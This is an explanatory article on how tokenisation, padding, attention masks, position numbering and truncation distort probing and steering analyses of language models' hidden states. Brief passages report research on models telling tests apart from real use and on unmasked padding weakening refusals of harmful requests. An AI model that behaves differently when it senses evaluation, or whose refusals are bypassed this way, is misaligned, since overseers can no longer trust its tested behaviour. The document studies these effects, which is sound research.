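# How tokenisation, padding and truncation affect probing and other analyses of language models' hidden states

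## How text becomes the hidden states that researchers analyse

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict text. It represents each small piece of the input as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every piece. The vector for one piece after a given layer is called a hidden state. Researchers record hidden states to find out what information a model carries and where, for instance whether the hidden states at some layer separate true statements from false ones. They sometimes also alter hidden states to change what the model writes.

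Before a language model runs, other software splits the text into tokens, adds special markers, pads short inputs to a common length and truncates long ones at a limit. A few lines of library code do all of this, so it is easy to overlook. But these steps affect the hidden states that researchers record, so two groups of texts can have different hidden states merely because the software prepared them differently.

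### From a sentence to tokens

*Putting it all together*, a chapter in Hugging Face's course on Transformers, the company's open-source library for running language models, uses the example sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The model in the chapter is DistilBERT, a small network with six layers.

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, the units a model takes in, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes the job as a series of stages. A normaliser standardises the text, a pre-tokeniser cuts it into rough chunks such as words, the main algorithm splits those chunks into tokens, and a post-processor adds special tokens. DistilBERT's normaliser, in the version used here, turns everything into lower case. The capitals in "HuggingFace" are therefore gone before the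 network starts, and no analysis of its hidden states could find them. The sentence comes out as 14 tokens:

i · ' · ve · been · waiting · for · a · hugging · ##face · course · my · whole · life · .

The two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

These pieces come from a vocabulary that an algorithm builds by counting strings in a training corpus. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most popular method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates this with a toy corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. "u" and "g" appear together 20 times, so "ug" becomes a token first, followed by "un", with 16. After those two merges, the tokeniser would split "hugs" into "h", "ug" and "s", and "bug", which is not in the corpus, into "b" and "ug". Merging stops when the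 vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose, which for GPT-2 was 50,257 entries.

DistilBERT uses WordPiece, which also merges pairs but scores each pair by dividing its count by the product of the counts of its two parts. On the toy corpus, "g" and "s" would merge first even though they occur together only five times. Their score is 5 / (20 × 5) = 0.05, compared with 20 / (36 × 20) = 0.028 for "u" and "g". A third method, Unigram, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes those least needed to represent the corpus.

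So the same sentence has no single correct split. ByT5, which treats each byte of text as a token, would receive the example sentence as 57 tokens, where DistilBERT receives 14. Subword tokenisers also differ from one another, especially outside English. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenisers, and they list how several of these split the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Multilingual BERT's tokeniser splits it into two tokens, "gün" and "sayısı", while GPT-2's, whose vocabulary was learned from English, splits it into seven: "g", "ü", "n", "say", "ı", "s", "ı".

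Researchers usually summarise such differences by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. DistilBERT's 14 tokens for 10 words give a fertility of 1.4. On parallel texts in English, Turkish and Farsi, Altıntaş and colleagues measured fertilities of 1.30, 3.20 and 4.91 for GPT-2's tokeniser, and 1.15, 1.99 and 1.53 for multilingual BERT's. Since a model computes one hidden state per token at each layer, text split by GPT-2's tokeniser yields nearly four times as many states per word in Farsi as in English.

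### Special tokens, padding, positions and the cut

DistilBERT's tokeniser next adds one special token at the start of the sentence and another at the end, as in the model's training texts, which brings the total from 14 tokens to 16. Models for conversation also use a chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens that show who is speaking and may insert a default instruction. Hugging Face's example code then switches off the tokeniser's automatic special tokens, because the template has already added them.

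Researchers usually run many texts at once, in a batch, and every text in a batch must have the same number of tokens. If the second sentence is "So have I!", it makes six tokens, including its two special ones. The tokeniser adds ten padding tokens to bring it up to 16, and produces an attention mask of six ones followed by ten zeros. According to Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation*, the library pads only when the user asks it to, either to the length of the longest text in the batch or to a fixed length. With padding to the longest text, the number of padding tokens added to a sentence depends on which other sentences are in its batch. With padding to a fixed length of 512, DistilBERT's maximum, even the longer sentence would get 496 padding tokens.

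Truncation is also off by default. With a limit of eight tokens, DistilBERT's tokeniser would keep "i've been waiting for" and the two special tokens, and drop the rest of the sentence.

The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. DistilBERT has a learned vector for each position from 0 to 511 and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. According to Hugging Face's *Glossary*, the library creates the position numbers if the user doesn't supply them. Other models encode the distance between two tokens instead.

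### What each token can draw on

The first vector for each token comes from a table, the embeddings. After that, each layer has an attention step, which updates the vector at one position by mixing in information from others. The weight of position j in the update of position i is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is a score that the layer computes from the two vectors. Bᵢⱼ is zero where i may draw on j and a very large negative number where it may not, which makes the weight practically zero. The attention mask has a zero for every padding position, and these zeros become large negative values of Bᵢⱼ.

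In a model with causal attention, B also blocks all later positions, so a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use causal attention because they are trained to predict the next token, which they could otherwise read from the input. In models with bidirectional attention, such as BERT and DistilBERT, each real token's state can depend on all the other real tokens.

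The type of attention determines how much a cut or a padding token can affect the hidden states. If the example sentence is cut after "waiting for", the states of the remaining text tokens stay the same in a causal model, apart from rounding, because they never depended on later text. In DistilBERT they all change. The state at "waiting", for example, can no longer draw on "course" and "life". A cut at the start changes the states of the remaining text tokens under either type of attention, since both types draw on earlier text.

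The side on which padding is added also matters. Without a padding mask, padding tokens can affect the hidden states of real tokens in a causal model only if they are on the left. In a bidirectional model, they can do so from either side.

### Choosing a layer, a token or an average

The library returns one array for the embeddings and one for each layer, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the shape of each as batch size × sequence length × vector size. DistilBERT's vectors have 768 entries, so the batch of two sentences yields seven arrays of 2 × 16 × 768. Together these hold 224 vectors, 70 of which belong to padding. The mask stops other tokens from drawing on padding tokens, but the network still computes a vector for each padding token, and the array doesn't indicate which vectors these are.

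From this block the researcher picks a layer and then either picks a token or pools. Pooling means reducing the states of several tokens to one vector. The simplest ways are to take the first token, to take the last, or to average:

h̄ = Σₜ mₜhₜ / Σₜ mₜ

where hₜ is the state at position t and mₜ its entry in the attention mask, one or zero. Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights come from training.

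Which of these makes sense depends on the kind of attention. In a causal model, the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the text, and only the last token can draw on all of it. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling methods while fine-tuning Gemma 2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With causal attention, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6 with last-token pooling and 84.5 with the mean. Much of that gap came from tasks with few training examples. On RTE, which has 2,490, the last token scored 86.6 and the mean 61.0, but on QQP, which has over 360,000, they scored 88.1 and 87.7. With bidirectional attention, the mean did slightly better than the last token, averaging 89.4 against 89.1.

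These figures do not carry over directly to the study of hidden states, because the model's weights were still being trained and could adjust to the pooling method, while a frozen model's weights cannot. That adjustment may also explain why left and right padding scored within about half a point of each other in the same experiments.

### Probes, trajectories and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property of the input from hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. For a property with two values, a linear probe has the form

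p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the property is readable from h by a weighted sum. But the training procedure rewards any difference that predicts the label. If the false statements in a dataset are longer than the true ones, a probe can score well on "truth" by picking up length.

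A trajectory is the sequence of hidden states across tokens at one layer, or across layers at one token. One simple statistic is its path length. Across T tokens this is

L = Σₜ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖, for t from 1 to T − 1

that is, the sum of the distances between neighbouring states. Dividing the straight-line distance from the first state to the last by L gives a measure of straightness, with 1 for a perfectly straight path. The tokeniser fixes the number of steps in the sum. Without special tokens, the example sentence has 13 steps in DistilBERT and would have 56 in ByT5.

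A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it as a difference of means. Given n₊ states from texts that show some trait, such as politeness, and n₋ states from texts that lack it,

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

To steer a model towards politeness, researchers can compute a vector v by subtracting the average hidden state of other texts from that of polite texts. During generation, they replace the hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Averaging cancels random variation within each set, but v keeps any systematic difference between the sets. If only the polite texts went through a chat template, v contains the effect of the template as well as politeness.

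### Removable errors and real changes of input

Preprocessing sometimes makes researchers record the wrong vectors. In the padded batch, the last position of "So have I!" holds a padding token's vector. An average that ignores the mask mixes ten padding vectors with six real ones, and if DistilBERT runs without the mask, the padding changes the hidden states of the real tokens. All of these errors can be fixed, because running the sentence alone, without padding, is an easy way to get the correct result for comparison. Once the code is correct, the two results should agree up to rounding.

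In other cases the code is correct, but the model received something other than the original text. Truncating a text, putting a message inside a chat template or changing the spacing of a word all change the model's input. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that many modern tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space. Moving one space in the Turkish phrase, to give "güns ayısı", turns multilingual BERT's two tokens into four. The resulting hidden states are correct for those inputs, so fixing the indexing or the mask will not recover the states for the original text.

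Researchers can correct a removable error by fixing the code and checking the result against the unpadded run. If the input itself has changed, they need to deal with it in the design of the experiment. They can treat every group of texts in the same way, repeat the analysis with another limit or template to see whether the finding holds, or narrow the claim to the input that the model received. Confusing the two kinds of problem wastes effort or hides a problem. For example, adding the number of padding tokens to a regression as a control only approximates what a correct mask would do exactly. Subtracting the average difference between truncated and full texts treats a real change of input as a removable error, but it cannot restore what the missing words would have contributed to any particular state.

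The same operation can belong in either class, depending on what the researcher reads. If a causal model receives only the first half of a document, the hidden state of each word in that half is the same as it would be in a full run. This includes the state at the last remaining token, but a researcher who uses that state as a summary of the document is summarising only the first half.

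## Batching inputs without changing their hidden states

A padded batch gives the same hidden states as separate runs, up to rounding, if no real token attends to a padding token and every real token keeps the position number it would have had alone. The researcher must then select the real tokens' vectors from the array. Code can get any of these three things wrong, usually without raising an error.

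### Missing attention masks

The tokeniser's attention mask has no effect unless the researcher's code passes it to the model. *Troubleshoot*, a page in Hugging Face's library documentation, shows this with a BERT model that has a two-way classifier on top. The batch contains two inputs, one of six tokens and one of a single token followed by five padding tokens. Without the mask, the model's two output scores (logits) for the second input are 0.132 and −0.168. With the mask, they are −0.101 and −0.406, the same as when the model processes that single token alone.

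Both scores moved by nearly the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changed, from 0.305 with the mask to 0.300 without it. The classifier's probabilities depend only on that gap, so a researcher who checked only the predicted class, or even its probability, would have missed the error.

If the user doesn't supply an attention mask, Hugging Face's Transformers library does not build one from the token IDs. Hugging Face gives two reasons: some models have no padding token, and some users want the model to attend to padding. Many scripts also reuse the end-of-sequence token as padding, so the ID alone can't show whether a token is padding or a real end-of-sequence token.

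Padding tokens still need to be masked when their vectors are all zeros. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses zero vectors as padding in its mathematical analysis to give instructions of different lengths the same shape. In a running model, however, an attention score of zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, so each unmasked padding token takes some weight away from the real tokens.

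### Position numbers that count the padding

With right padding, the real tokens come first, so their numbers start at 0 whether or not the code takes the padding into account. With left padding, the code has to skip the padding tokens. The usual rule computes the number at position t from the mask:

pₜ = max(0, m₁ + … + mₜ − 1)

For the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, this gives positions 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Counting the padding too would give 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and put the first real token at position 2.

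The library's text-generation function uses such a rule. But researchers who only want hidden states usually call the model directly, and for Llama the direct call has numbered the whole row from 0 regardless of the mask. The forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2* describes the same problem for GPT-2, where the code numbers the tokens as if the padding were on the right if the user pads on the left and supplies no position numbers. Two scripts with the same weights, text and mask can therefore record different hidden states if only one of them uses the generation function.

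How much left padding changes the hidden states depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and DistilBERT add a learned vector for each position. If "So have I!" has ten padding tokens on its left, DistilBERT adds the vectors for positions 10 to 15 to its six tokens instead of those for 0 to 5. This changes all the hidden states, even with a correct mask. Shorter texts have more padding, so their positions shift further, and a probe can detect traces of text length in the hidden states.

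Left padding changes the position vectors of the real tokens in encoders such as BERT. Suganthan and colleagues leave this out when they write that the padding side makes no difference in these models because attention ignores the padding tokens and their position vectors.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen use rotary positions. Before an attention layer compares two tokens, it rotates the vectors it has computed from them, q for token i and k for token j, by angles proportional to their position numbers. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

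sᵢⱼ = (Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

where Rₙ is the rotation for position n. Only the distance j − i matters. If left padding adds ten to both i and j, the distance stays the same, and so do the hidden states, up to rounding.

This holds only when every token's position shifts by the same amount. If the position numbers count padding, then padding between an instruction and the question after it increases the distance between them. Some long-context models also change their rotation speeds once the position numbers exceed a limit, and padding can push a row over that limit. Passing position numbers computed from the attention mask avoids both problems.

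### Recurrent layers

Some models, such as Mamba, use recurrent layers in place of attention, and hybrid models mix the two. A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and keeps a running state. In simplified form,

zₜ = aₜzₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the input at position t, and aₜ and bₜ control how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much of the new input it adds.

Such a layer has no attention weights for a mask to set to zero, so padding on the left enters the running state before the first real token and can affect everything after it. To prevent this, the layer's code has to use the mask another way, such as by setting xₜ to zero at padding positions. A state that starts at zero then stays at zero until the text begins.

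Padding on the right cannot affect the outputs at real tokens, but it can change the final running state. This can happen even if the padding inputs are zero, because the layer keeps multiplying the old state by aₜ. Researchers who want to use the running state as a summary of the text should take it at the last real token.

### Reading the last real token

Many scripts get the last token's state by reading the vector at index −1, the end of the row. With right padding, this is a padding vector for any text shorter than the longest in the batch. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a copy of a change to the library's code, tokenisers pad on the right by default, but the library's text-generation pipeline now switches to left padding for causal models. Hugging Face's *Text generation* recommends left padding for generation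 because models have not learned to continue a text from padding tokens. A script that keeps the tokeniser's default therefore reads the wrong vector for shorter texts, even though index −1 is correct in scripts that follow the generation examples.

A common repair is to count the ones in the mask and subtract one. For a text of six tokens in a row of 16, this gives index 5, counting from 0. That is correct for right padding, but with left padding the text occupies indices 10 to 15, and index 5 is a padding token. The rule that works on either side is to take the last position where the mask is one:

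t* = max { t : mₜ = 1 }

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the attention mask to find the last real token in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, because causal models differ in their padding conventions. The study compares sentences that differ in one detail and measures how far the change moves a re-encoded version of the hidden state. One pair from chest X-ray reports is "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion". The second sentence is a word shorter, so in a right-padded batch, reading both hidden states at index −1 could compare a full stop with a padding token. The result would then mix that difference with the effect of the negation.

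In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates test prompts from real use. They built steering vectors from 204 prompts, each a question with "(A)" or "(B)" as its answer, and report that fixed indices frequently landed on padding tokens or the end-of-sequence token. They then chose an index for each model that fell on the closing parenthesis of the answer. This was the third position from the end for three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3 8B, and the second from the end for two Phi-3 models.

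Singh and Chaudhary give no results for the vectors from the wrong positions, so the size of the error is unknown. Their new indices count from the end of the row, so they are correct only if nothing follows the text, as with left padding or single prompts. Searching for the parenthesis among the real tokens would work in any batch. Selecting the last real token would not have been enough alone, because that token can be an end marker, as can also happen with chat templates.

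A probe trained on padding vectors by mistake may still do well, so the mistake can go unnoticed. With right padding in a causal model, the padding comes after the text, and the mask usually lets padding positions attend to the earlier text tokens. Their vectors can thus contain a good deal of information about the text.

When inputs to a causal model are padded on the left, the first padding token has nothing to attend to. Depending on the code, its attention weights either spread evenly over the whole sequence or become NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result). Real tokens never attend to this position, but NaN weights make its hidden state NaN too. A script that averages hidden states by multiplying each vector by its mask entry will then return NaN, because zero times NaN is still NaN. Selecting the real tokens' vectors before averaging is safer.

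### The first token

In many causal models, the first token's hidden state is much larger than all the others from the early layers on. A few of its entries, called massive activations, can be hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to an attention step. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so training tends to turn it into an attention sink, a place for unneeded weight. The large entries make the token easy to pick out, and the model learns to pass on very little from it, so the weight does little harm.

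Many models have a special beginning-of-sequence token in this place. In a causal model this token cannot draw on anything that follows it, so its hidden state at a given layer is the same vector c for every text, up to rounding. An average over T tokens that includes it is

h̄ = c/T + (1/T) Σₜ hₜ, for t from 2 to T

Suppose c, the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token, has length 1,000 and the other states average to a vector of length 50. In a text of 10 tokens, c contributes a vector of length 100 to the overall average and the other tokens contribute one of length 45. In a text of 100 tokens, the contributions are 10 and 49.5. The averages of short texts would all point largely along c and look alike whatever the texts were about, and the average would change with the number of tokens. Leaving the beginning-of-sequence token out of the average removes its direct contribution.

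If the beginning-of-sequence token is missing, for example because the script turned off special tokens and did not use a template, the first word of the text comes first and often takes on the extreme state. The average then includes that word's very large vector, and dropping the first position removes the word from the analysis. Some model families, such as Qwen 2.5, do not use a beginning-of-sequence token.

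A doubled token usually arises when a template inserts one copy and the tokeniser adds another. All later tokens then move up by one position and can attend to an extra token. The second copy may also have an extreme state, in which case dropping only the first position leaves a large vector in the average. With left padding, dropping index 0 doesn't remove even the first copy, because that index holds a padding token. Printing the first few real tokens of some rows is enough to catch both mistakes.

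### Ten models with unmasked padding

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured how far hidden states move when the mask is wrong. They tested ten instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, Qwen with 1.8 and 7 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They put 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 128 padding tokens before each prompt and deliberately marked them as real input. The results are therefore not evidence against padding with a correct mask.

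The measure of drift was a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged over layers and prompts:

δ₍ₖ₎ = (1/|D|) Σₓ (1/L) Σₗ cos(xˡ, xˡ₍ₖ₎)

Here D is a set of 128 prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and L is the number of layers. The states at layer l without and with the padding are xˡ and xˡ₍ₖ₎. The similarity fell significantly in both Llama 2 models, in Qwen 1.8B and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and much less in the other six. The two Gemma models were strongly resistant. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that stray padding affects later Llama versions less and the smaller Qwen models more.

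An average over layers can hide a large change in a few of them, and high similarity did not guarantee normal behaviour. Qwen 7B's generated text became much worse, even though the model was not among the four whose hidden states drifted most. The study also found that unmasked padding can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Himelstein and colleagues tested whether groups of prompts stay apart under padding, using 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 128 harmful ones from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. They computed a silhouette score, which is high when prompts lie close to their own group and far from the other. The score had no clear relationship with the amount of padding, though it dropped slightly in most models. This is weak reassurance about a faulty batch, because every prompt in the experiment had the same amount of padding. In a real batch, shorter texts have more padding,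 so if the harmful prompts were shorter than the harmless ones, the error would affect the two groups differently.

Himelstein and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, the difference between the states of harmful and harmless prompts, and compared it with and without padding using the same kind of layer-averaged cosine. The results closely resembled those for the hidden states themselves. Subtraction would cancel the effect of padding if padding added the same vector to every prompt's state. Where the direction changed, padding must therefore have shifted the two groups differently, even though k was the same for both. A steering vector computed from such a batch would also be wrong.

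The design simultaneously lets the real tokens attend to the padding, raises their position numbers by k, and puts a padding token first in the row. All ten models use rotary positions, so the rise in position numbers should have practically no effect by itself. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) supports this with a harsher change, subtracting 200 from the position numbers of only the 400th to 600th tokens. This had a minor effect on the part of the hidden states that varies with position. Preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens changed that part considerably.

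Attention to the padding is therefore the more likely cause of the drift that Himelstein and colleagues found, but part of this effect could come from losing the usual attention sink. Two more conditions would help separate the causes. One would mask the padding but still count it in the position numbers, to show the effect of the numbering alone. The other would place unmasked padding after the beginning-of-sequence token, so that this token stays first.

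The choice of padding token may also have contributed to the differences between models. Hugging Face notes that the original Llama 2 marks padding with −1, which is not a token in the vocabulary, so anyone who feeds padding to the model as real input must choose another token. Himelstein and colleagues do not say which tokens they used.

### Rounding that depends on the batch

Even correct code rarely gives results that are identical to the last digit. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits and represents only even numbers between 256 and 512. If a program stores every intermediate sum in this format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

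Graphics processors usually keep intermediate sums at a higher precision, so their errors are smaller than this. But the order in which their software adds numbers depends partly on the shape of the arrays, which changes with the batch size and the padded length. The resulting small differences then pass through all the following layers.

In *Bug Report*, the Hugging Face user atbolsh measured such differences in Gemma 4 12B, running in bfloat16. The script compared the next-token scores for a 282-token prompt, which included one image, with and without left padding. It masked the padding and computed the position numbers from the mask. For 12 of the 13 padding lengths, the largest change in any score was between 0.41 and 0.70. Sharing a batch with another prompt changed the scores for a longer, unpadded prompt by up to 0.55, so changes of this size can occur without any error in handling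 padding. The highest scores were around 27, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

With seven padding tokens, however, the largest change was 40.2, and the model's top prediction switched from an ordinary word to an audio marker. The user later found that the failure occurs only when the total padded length is one more than a multiple of 32 (here, 282 + 7 = 289), so a check with a single padding length would probably have missed it. Google reproduced the problem, which did not affect prompts without an image.

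Tolerances that are too strict cause false alarms. In the forum thread *Ask for help*, a user supplied masks and position numbers, but the batched and single-run scores still failed a comparison with a relative tolerance of 0.001 and an absolute tolerance of 0.00001. In bfloat16, one rounding can cause a relative error of about 0.004 (2⁻⁸), so that comparison can fail even when the code is correct. The largest such error is about 0.0005 in float16 and 0.00000006 in float32.

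### A padding-equivalence test

The most direct check is to run the same text with and without padding and compare the hidden states of every real token:

1. Choose a few texts of different lengths and run each one alone, without padding.
2. Run the same texts with padding on the right and then on the left, using several amounts of padding. Include the padded lengths that occur in the study.
3. Match the real tokens by their order in the text and compute the relative difference ‖h_padded − h_alone‖ / ‖h_alone‖ for every token and layer.
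4. Pass both versions through the code that picks a token or averages, and compare the resulting vectors too.

A relative difference is better than an absolute one because the first token's hidden state has large entries. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers around 1,000 are 4 apart, so an absolute difference of 4 is harmless there but would be a serious error in much smaller entries.

It helps to run the test first in 32-bit precision, where rounding differences are usually well below a limit of 0.001, so anything above that limit is worth investigating. The researcher can then repeat the test in the precision used in the study. To set a limit for that precision, they can run a text in a batch of identical copies, without padding, and compare the result with running the text by itself. Any difference comes from batching alone, and padded runs should differ by no more than a small multiple of it.

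The two padding sides reveal different errors. This is how the states of the real tokens respond to the most common ones:

| Error | Right padding | Left padding |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, bidirectional attention | Changed | Changed |
| No mask, causal attention | Unchanged | Changed |
| Numbering counts padding, learned positions | Unchanged | Changed |
| Numbering counts padding, rotary positions | Unchanged | Unchanged |

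A causal model therefore passes the right-padded test even if the code never supplies a mask, and only the left-padded run reveals the missing mask. If the code reads the wrong index, the table doesn't show the error because the states themselves are correct. The fourth step compares the final vectors to catch this error.

If the test fails and the cause is unclear, the researcher can run the texts one at a time or batch only texts with the same number of tokens. Hugging Face also describes a way to train without padding, which joins the texts of a batch into one long row and passes on the boundaries between them. This method requires attention software that supports such boundaries and no attention mask, since a mask would conflict with the joined layout. If the boundaries are missing or wrong, the tokens of one text can attend to the texts before it.

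## Choosing the maximum length and which end to cut

The model receives only part of a text that exceeds the maximum length, even when the masks and positions are correct. The hidden states are correct for the remaining tokens, but the label usually applies to the whole text. Whether a probe trained on those states supports a claim about the whole text depends on what truncation removed.

### What a cut can do to a probe

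Suppose a hotel review praises the breakfast and the view for 500 words and ends "but we won't be going back". A rater who reads the whole review labels it negative. If the tokeniser keeps only the first 384 tokens, the probe gets hidden states computed from the praise alone, paired with a negative label. In testing, the probe usually predicts "positive" and is marked wrong. In training, it learns to associate praise with the negative label. The low accuracy then looks like evidence that the model represents sentiment poorly.

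A cut can also make two different texts identical in datasets of pairs that share a long opening, such as two answers to the same question. If the two texts have opposite labels, a probe gets exactly one of them right, because it gives the same output for the same input. When a fraction r of all texts belongs to such pairs, no probe can have an accuracy above 1 − r/2.

Truncation can raise accuracy as well, if it affects one class more than the other. Whole texts mostly end with a full stop or a closing marker, while truncated ones mostly stop in mid-sentence, and the last token's hidden state can easily carry that difference. If the limit cuts a share r₁ of the texts in one class and r₀ in the other, and the classes are equally common, a probe that detects nothing but the cut can reach an accuracy of

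½ + |r₁ − r₀| / 2

With rates of 30% and 10%, that is 60%.

### 649 identical pairs in a study of preferences

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tests whether a model's hidden states show which of two replies a person preferred. The effect of truncation in this study can be worked out down to individual pairs of conversations. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, and Kirin averages the hidden states over the tokens after each pass, or loop. The data come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The two conversations in a pair are identical except for that reply.

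The main probe is a logistic regression without an intercept on the difference between the two averages:

score = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

A positive score means the probe picks the reply the person chose. Kirin trained the probe on 32,000 pairs and tested it on another 8,000.

In version 2 of the preprint, the tokeniser cut every conversation after 384 tokens. The replies come at the end, so in long conversations the cut removed the text in which the pair differed. Of the 8,000 test pairs, 649 (8.1%) were identical token for token after the cut, 615 because their replies differed only beyond the limit and 34 because their texts were already identical in the dataset. For all 649, the difference between the averages was exactly zero, and so was the score. The scoring rule counted a pair as correct only if its score was positive, so all 649 counted as errors.

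Version 2 reported an accuracy of 56.5%, or 4,520 correct pairs out of 8,000. All 4,520 are among the pairs whose inputs differ, so the accuracy on those is

4,520 / (8,000 − 649) = 4,520 / 7,351 = 61.5%

Giving each tied pair half credit, as for a coin toss, keeps all 8,000 pairs in the count:

(4,520 + 649/2) / 8,000 = 60.6%

The higher figure excludes some pairs, mostly long conversations, so it describes a slightly different set. Kirin's new headline accuracy is also 61.5%, but the match is a coincidence. The new figure comes from all 8,000 pairs, cut at the start instead of the end, and uses only the last loop, whereas version 2 used all four.

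For version 3, Kirin kept the last 384 tokens of each conversation. Only the 34 pairs with identical texts remained tied, and the probe on all four loops scored 60.6% with half credit for ties. That matches the corrected figure for the old truncation, so the way ties were scored explains the entire overall increase. The missing replies may still have carried information. If the probe had picked the right reply in 61.5% of the 615 restored pairs instead of half of them, the total would have risen by only 0.9 points, and the 95% interval around the result runs from 59.5% to 61.6%. Cutting the start also changed the other long conversations, and the probe may have lost some accuracy on those.

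The scores were exactly zero because Kirin ran both members of each pair in the same batch. In different batches, rounding could have given identical texts slightly different hidden states. The probe would then have picked correctly in about half of these pairs by chance, and the problem would not have been visible in the scores. Comparing token sequences is therefore a safer way to find identical inputs than counting tied scores.

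In training, a pair with a difference of zero adds nothing to the gradient, so it neither helps nor harms this probe. A probe that labels each reply separately is trained on the same vector twice, once labelled "chosen" and once "rejected", which pulls its prediction for that vector towards 50%.

Longer limits left fewer identical pairs. Kirin also tested a nonlinear evaluator, a small network trained for version 1, on the 8,552 pairs in the dataset's test split. Cutting the end at 768 tokens left 125 identical pairs, and excluding them raised accuracy from 63.9% to 64.6%. Cutting at 1,024 tokens left 68, and excluding them raised accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. The linear probes used other pairs, so the drop in the share of identical pairs from 8.1% to about 1% isn't purely an effect of the limit.

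### Order bias and leakage in the same study

Two other faults had changed the results much more. Version 1 had reported 95.2% accuracy for the nonlinear evaluator, which takes both replies as input, but had always put the preferred reply first. Kirin repeated this test and got 94.9%, then swapped the replies and got 19.2%. The evaluator had mostly learned to favour whichever reply came first. Its accuracy is 64.7% when each pair is scored in both orders.

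The other fault was leakage between training and test data. Version 1 had turned each pair into two rows, one with the difference Δ and one with −Δ, and then split the data by row, so the test set contained mirror images of training rows. If a linear probe without an intercept classifies Δ correctly, it also classifies −Δ correctly. The probe scored 84.5% with this split, but scores about 61% when both rows of each pair are assigned to the same set.

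Kirin reports an effect of 23 to 33 points for these two faults and four to five for truncation. Keeping the right end of the text would have corrected neither fault. But the truncation error survived one round of corrections, perhaps because it made the result look weaker and researchers tend to be more suspicious of results that look too good.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on one model family and one dataset. The evaluator's results also vary between runs. When Kirin repeated a run with the same settings on Ouro-RLTT, a fine-tuned version of the model, 311 of the 8,552 pairs changed sign, most of them with scores near zero, and the accuracy moved by 0.55 points. Kirin suggests batch-dependent rounding as a plausible cause but did not test this. The 0.09 points at 1,024 tokens are well below that 0.55-point change. The variation doesn't affect the count of 649 identical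 inputs, which depends only on the texts, the tokeniser and the limit.

### Which part of a text to keep

Tokenisers usually cut the end of a text that is too long. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* that this works well when the important information comes early, and that a model fine-tuned on such openings can outperform more elaborate methods. Longer documents tend to spread the information more evenly, so cutting the end can reduce performance a great deal. A probe trained on openings learns mostly from headlines, greetings and questions, and much less from conclusions and answers.

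In causal models, cutting the end of a text leaves the remaining hidden states unchanged, so a researcher can run each text once at the longest feasible length and take the hidden states for every shorter limit from that run. Cutting the start instead means running the remaining text through the model again for each limit.

Cutting the start suits conversations in which the label depends on the last reply, but it removes instructions, definitions and the names that later pronouns refer to. In paired data, where two replies follow the same conversation, it can also remove more context from one member of the pair than from the other. With a limit of 384 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens leaves room for 284 tokens of conversation, but a reply of 200 leaves room for only 184. The difference between the two members' hidden states then reflects the missing context as well as the reply. Removing the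 same number of tokens from the shared part of both members avoids this.

If text is already in a chat template, cutting the start can remove the special tokens that open the conversation, and cutting the end can remove the marker that opens the model's turn, where many probes read the hidden state. Shortening the messages before applying the template avoids both problems.

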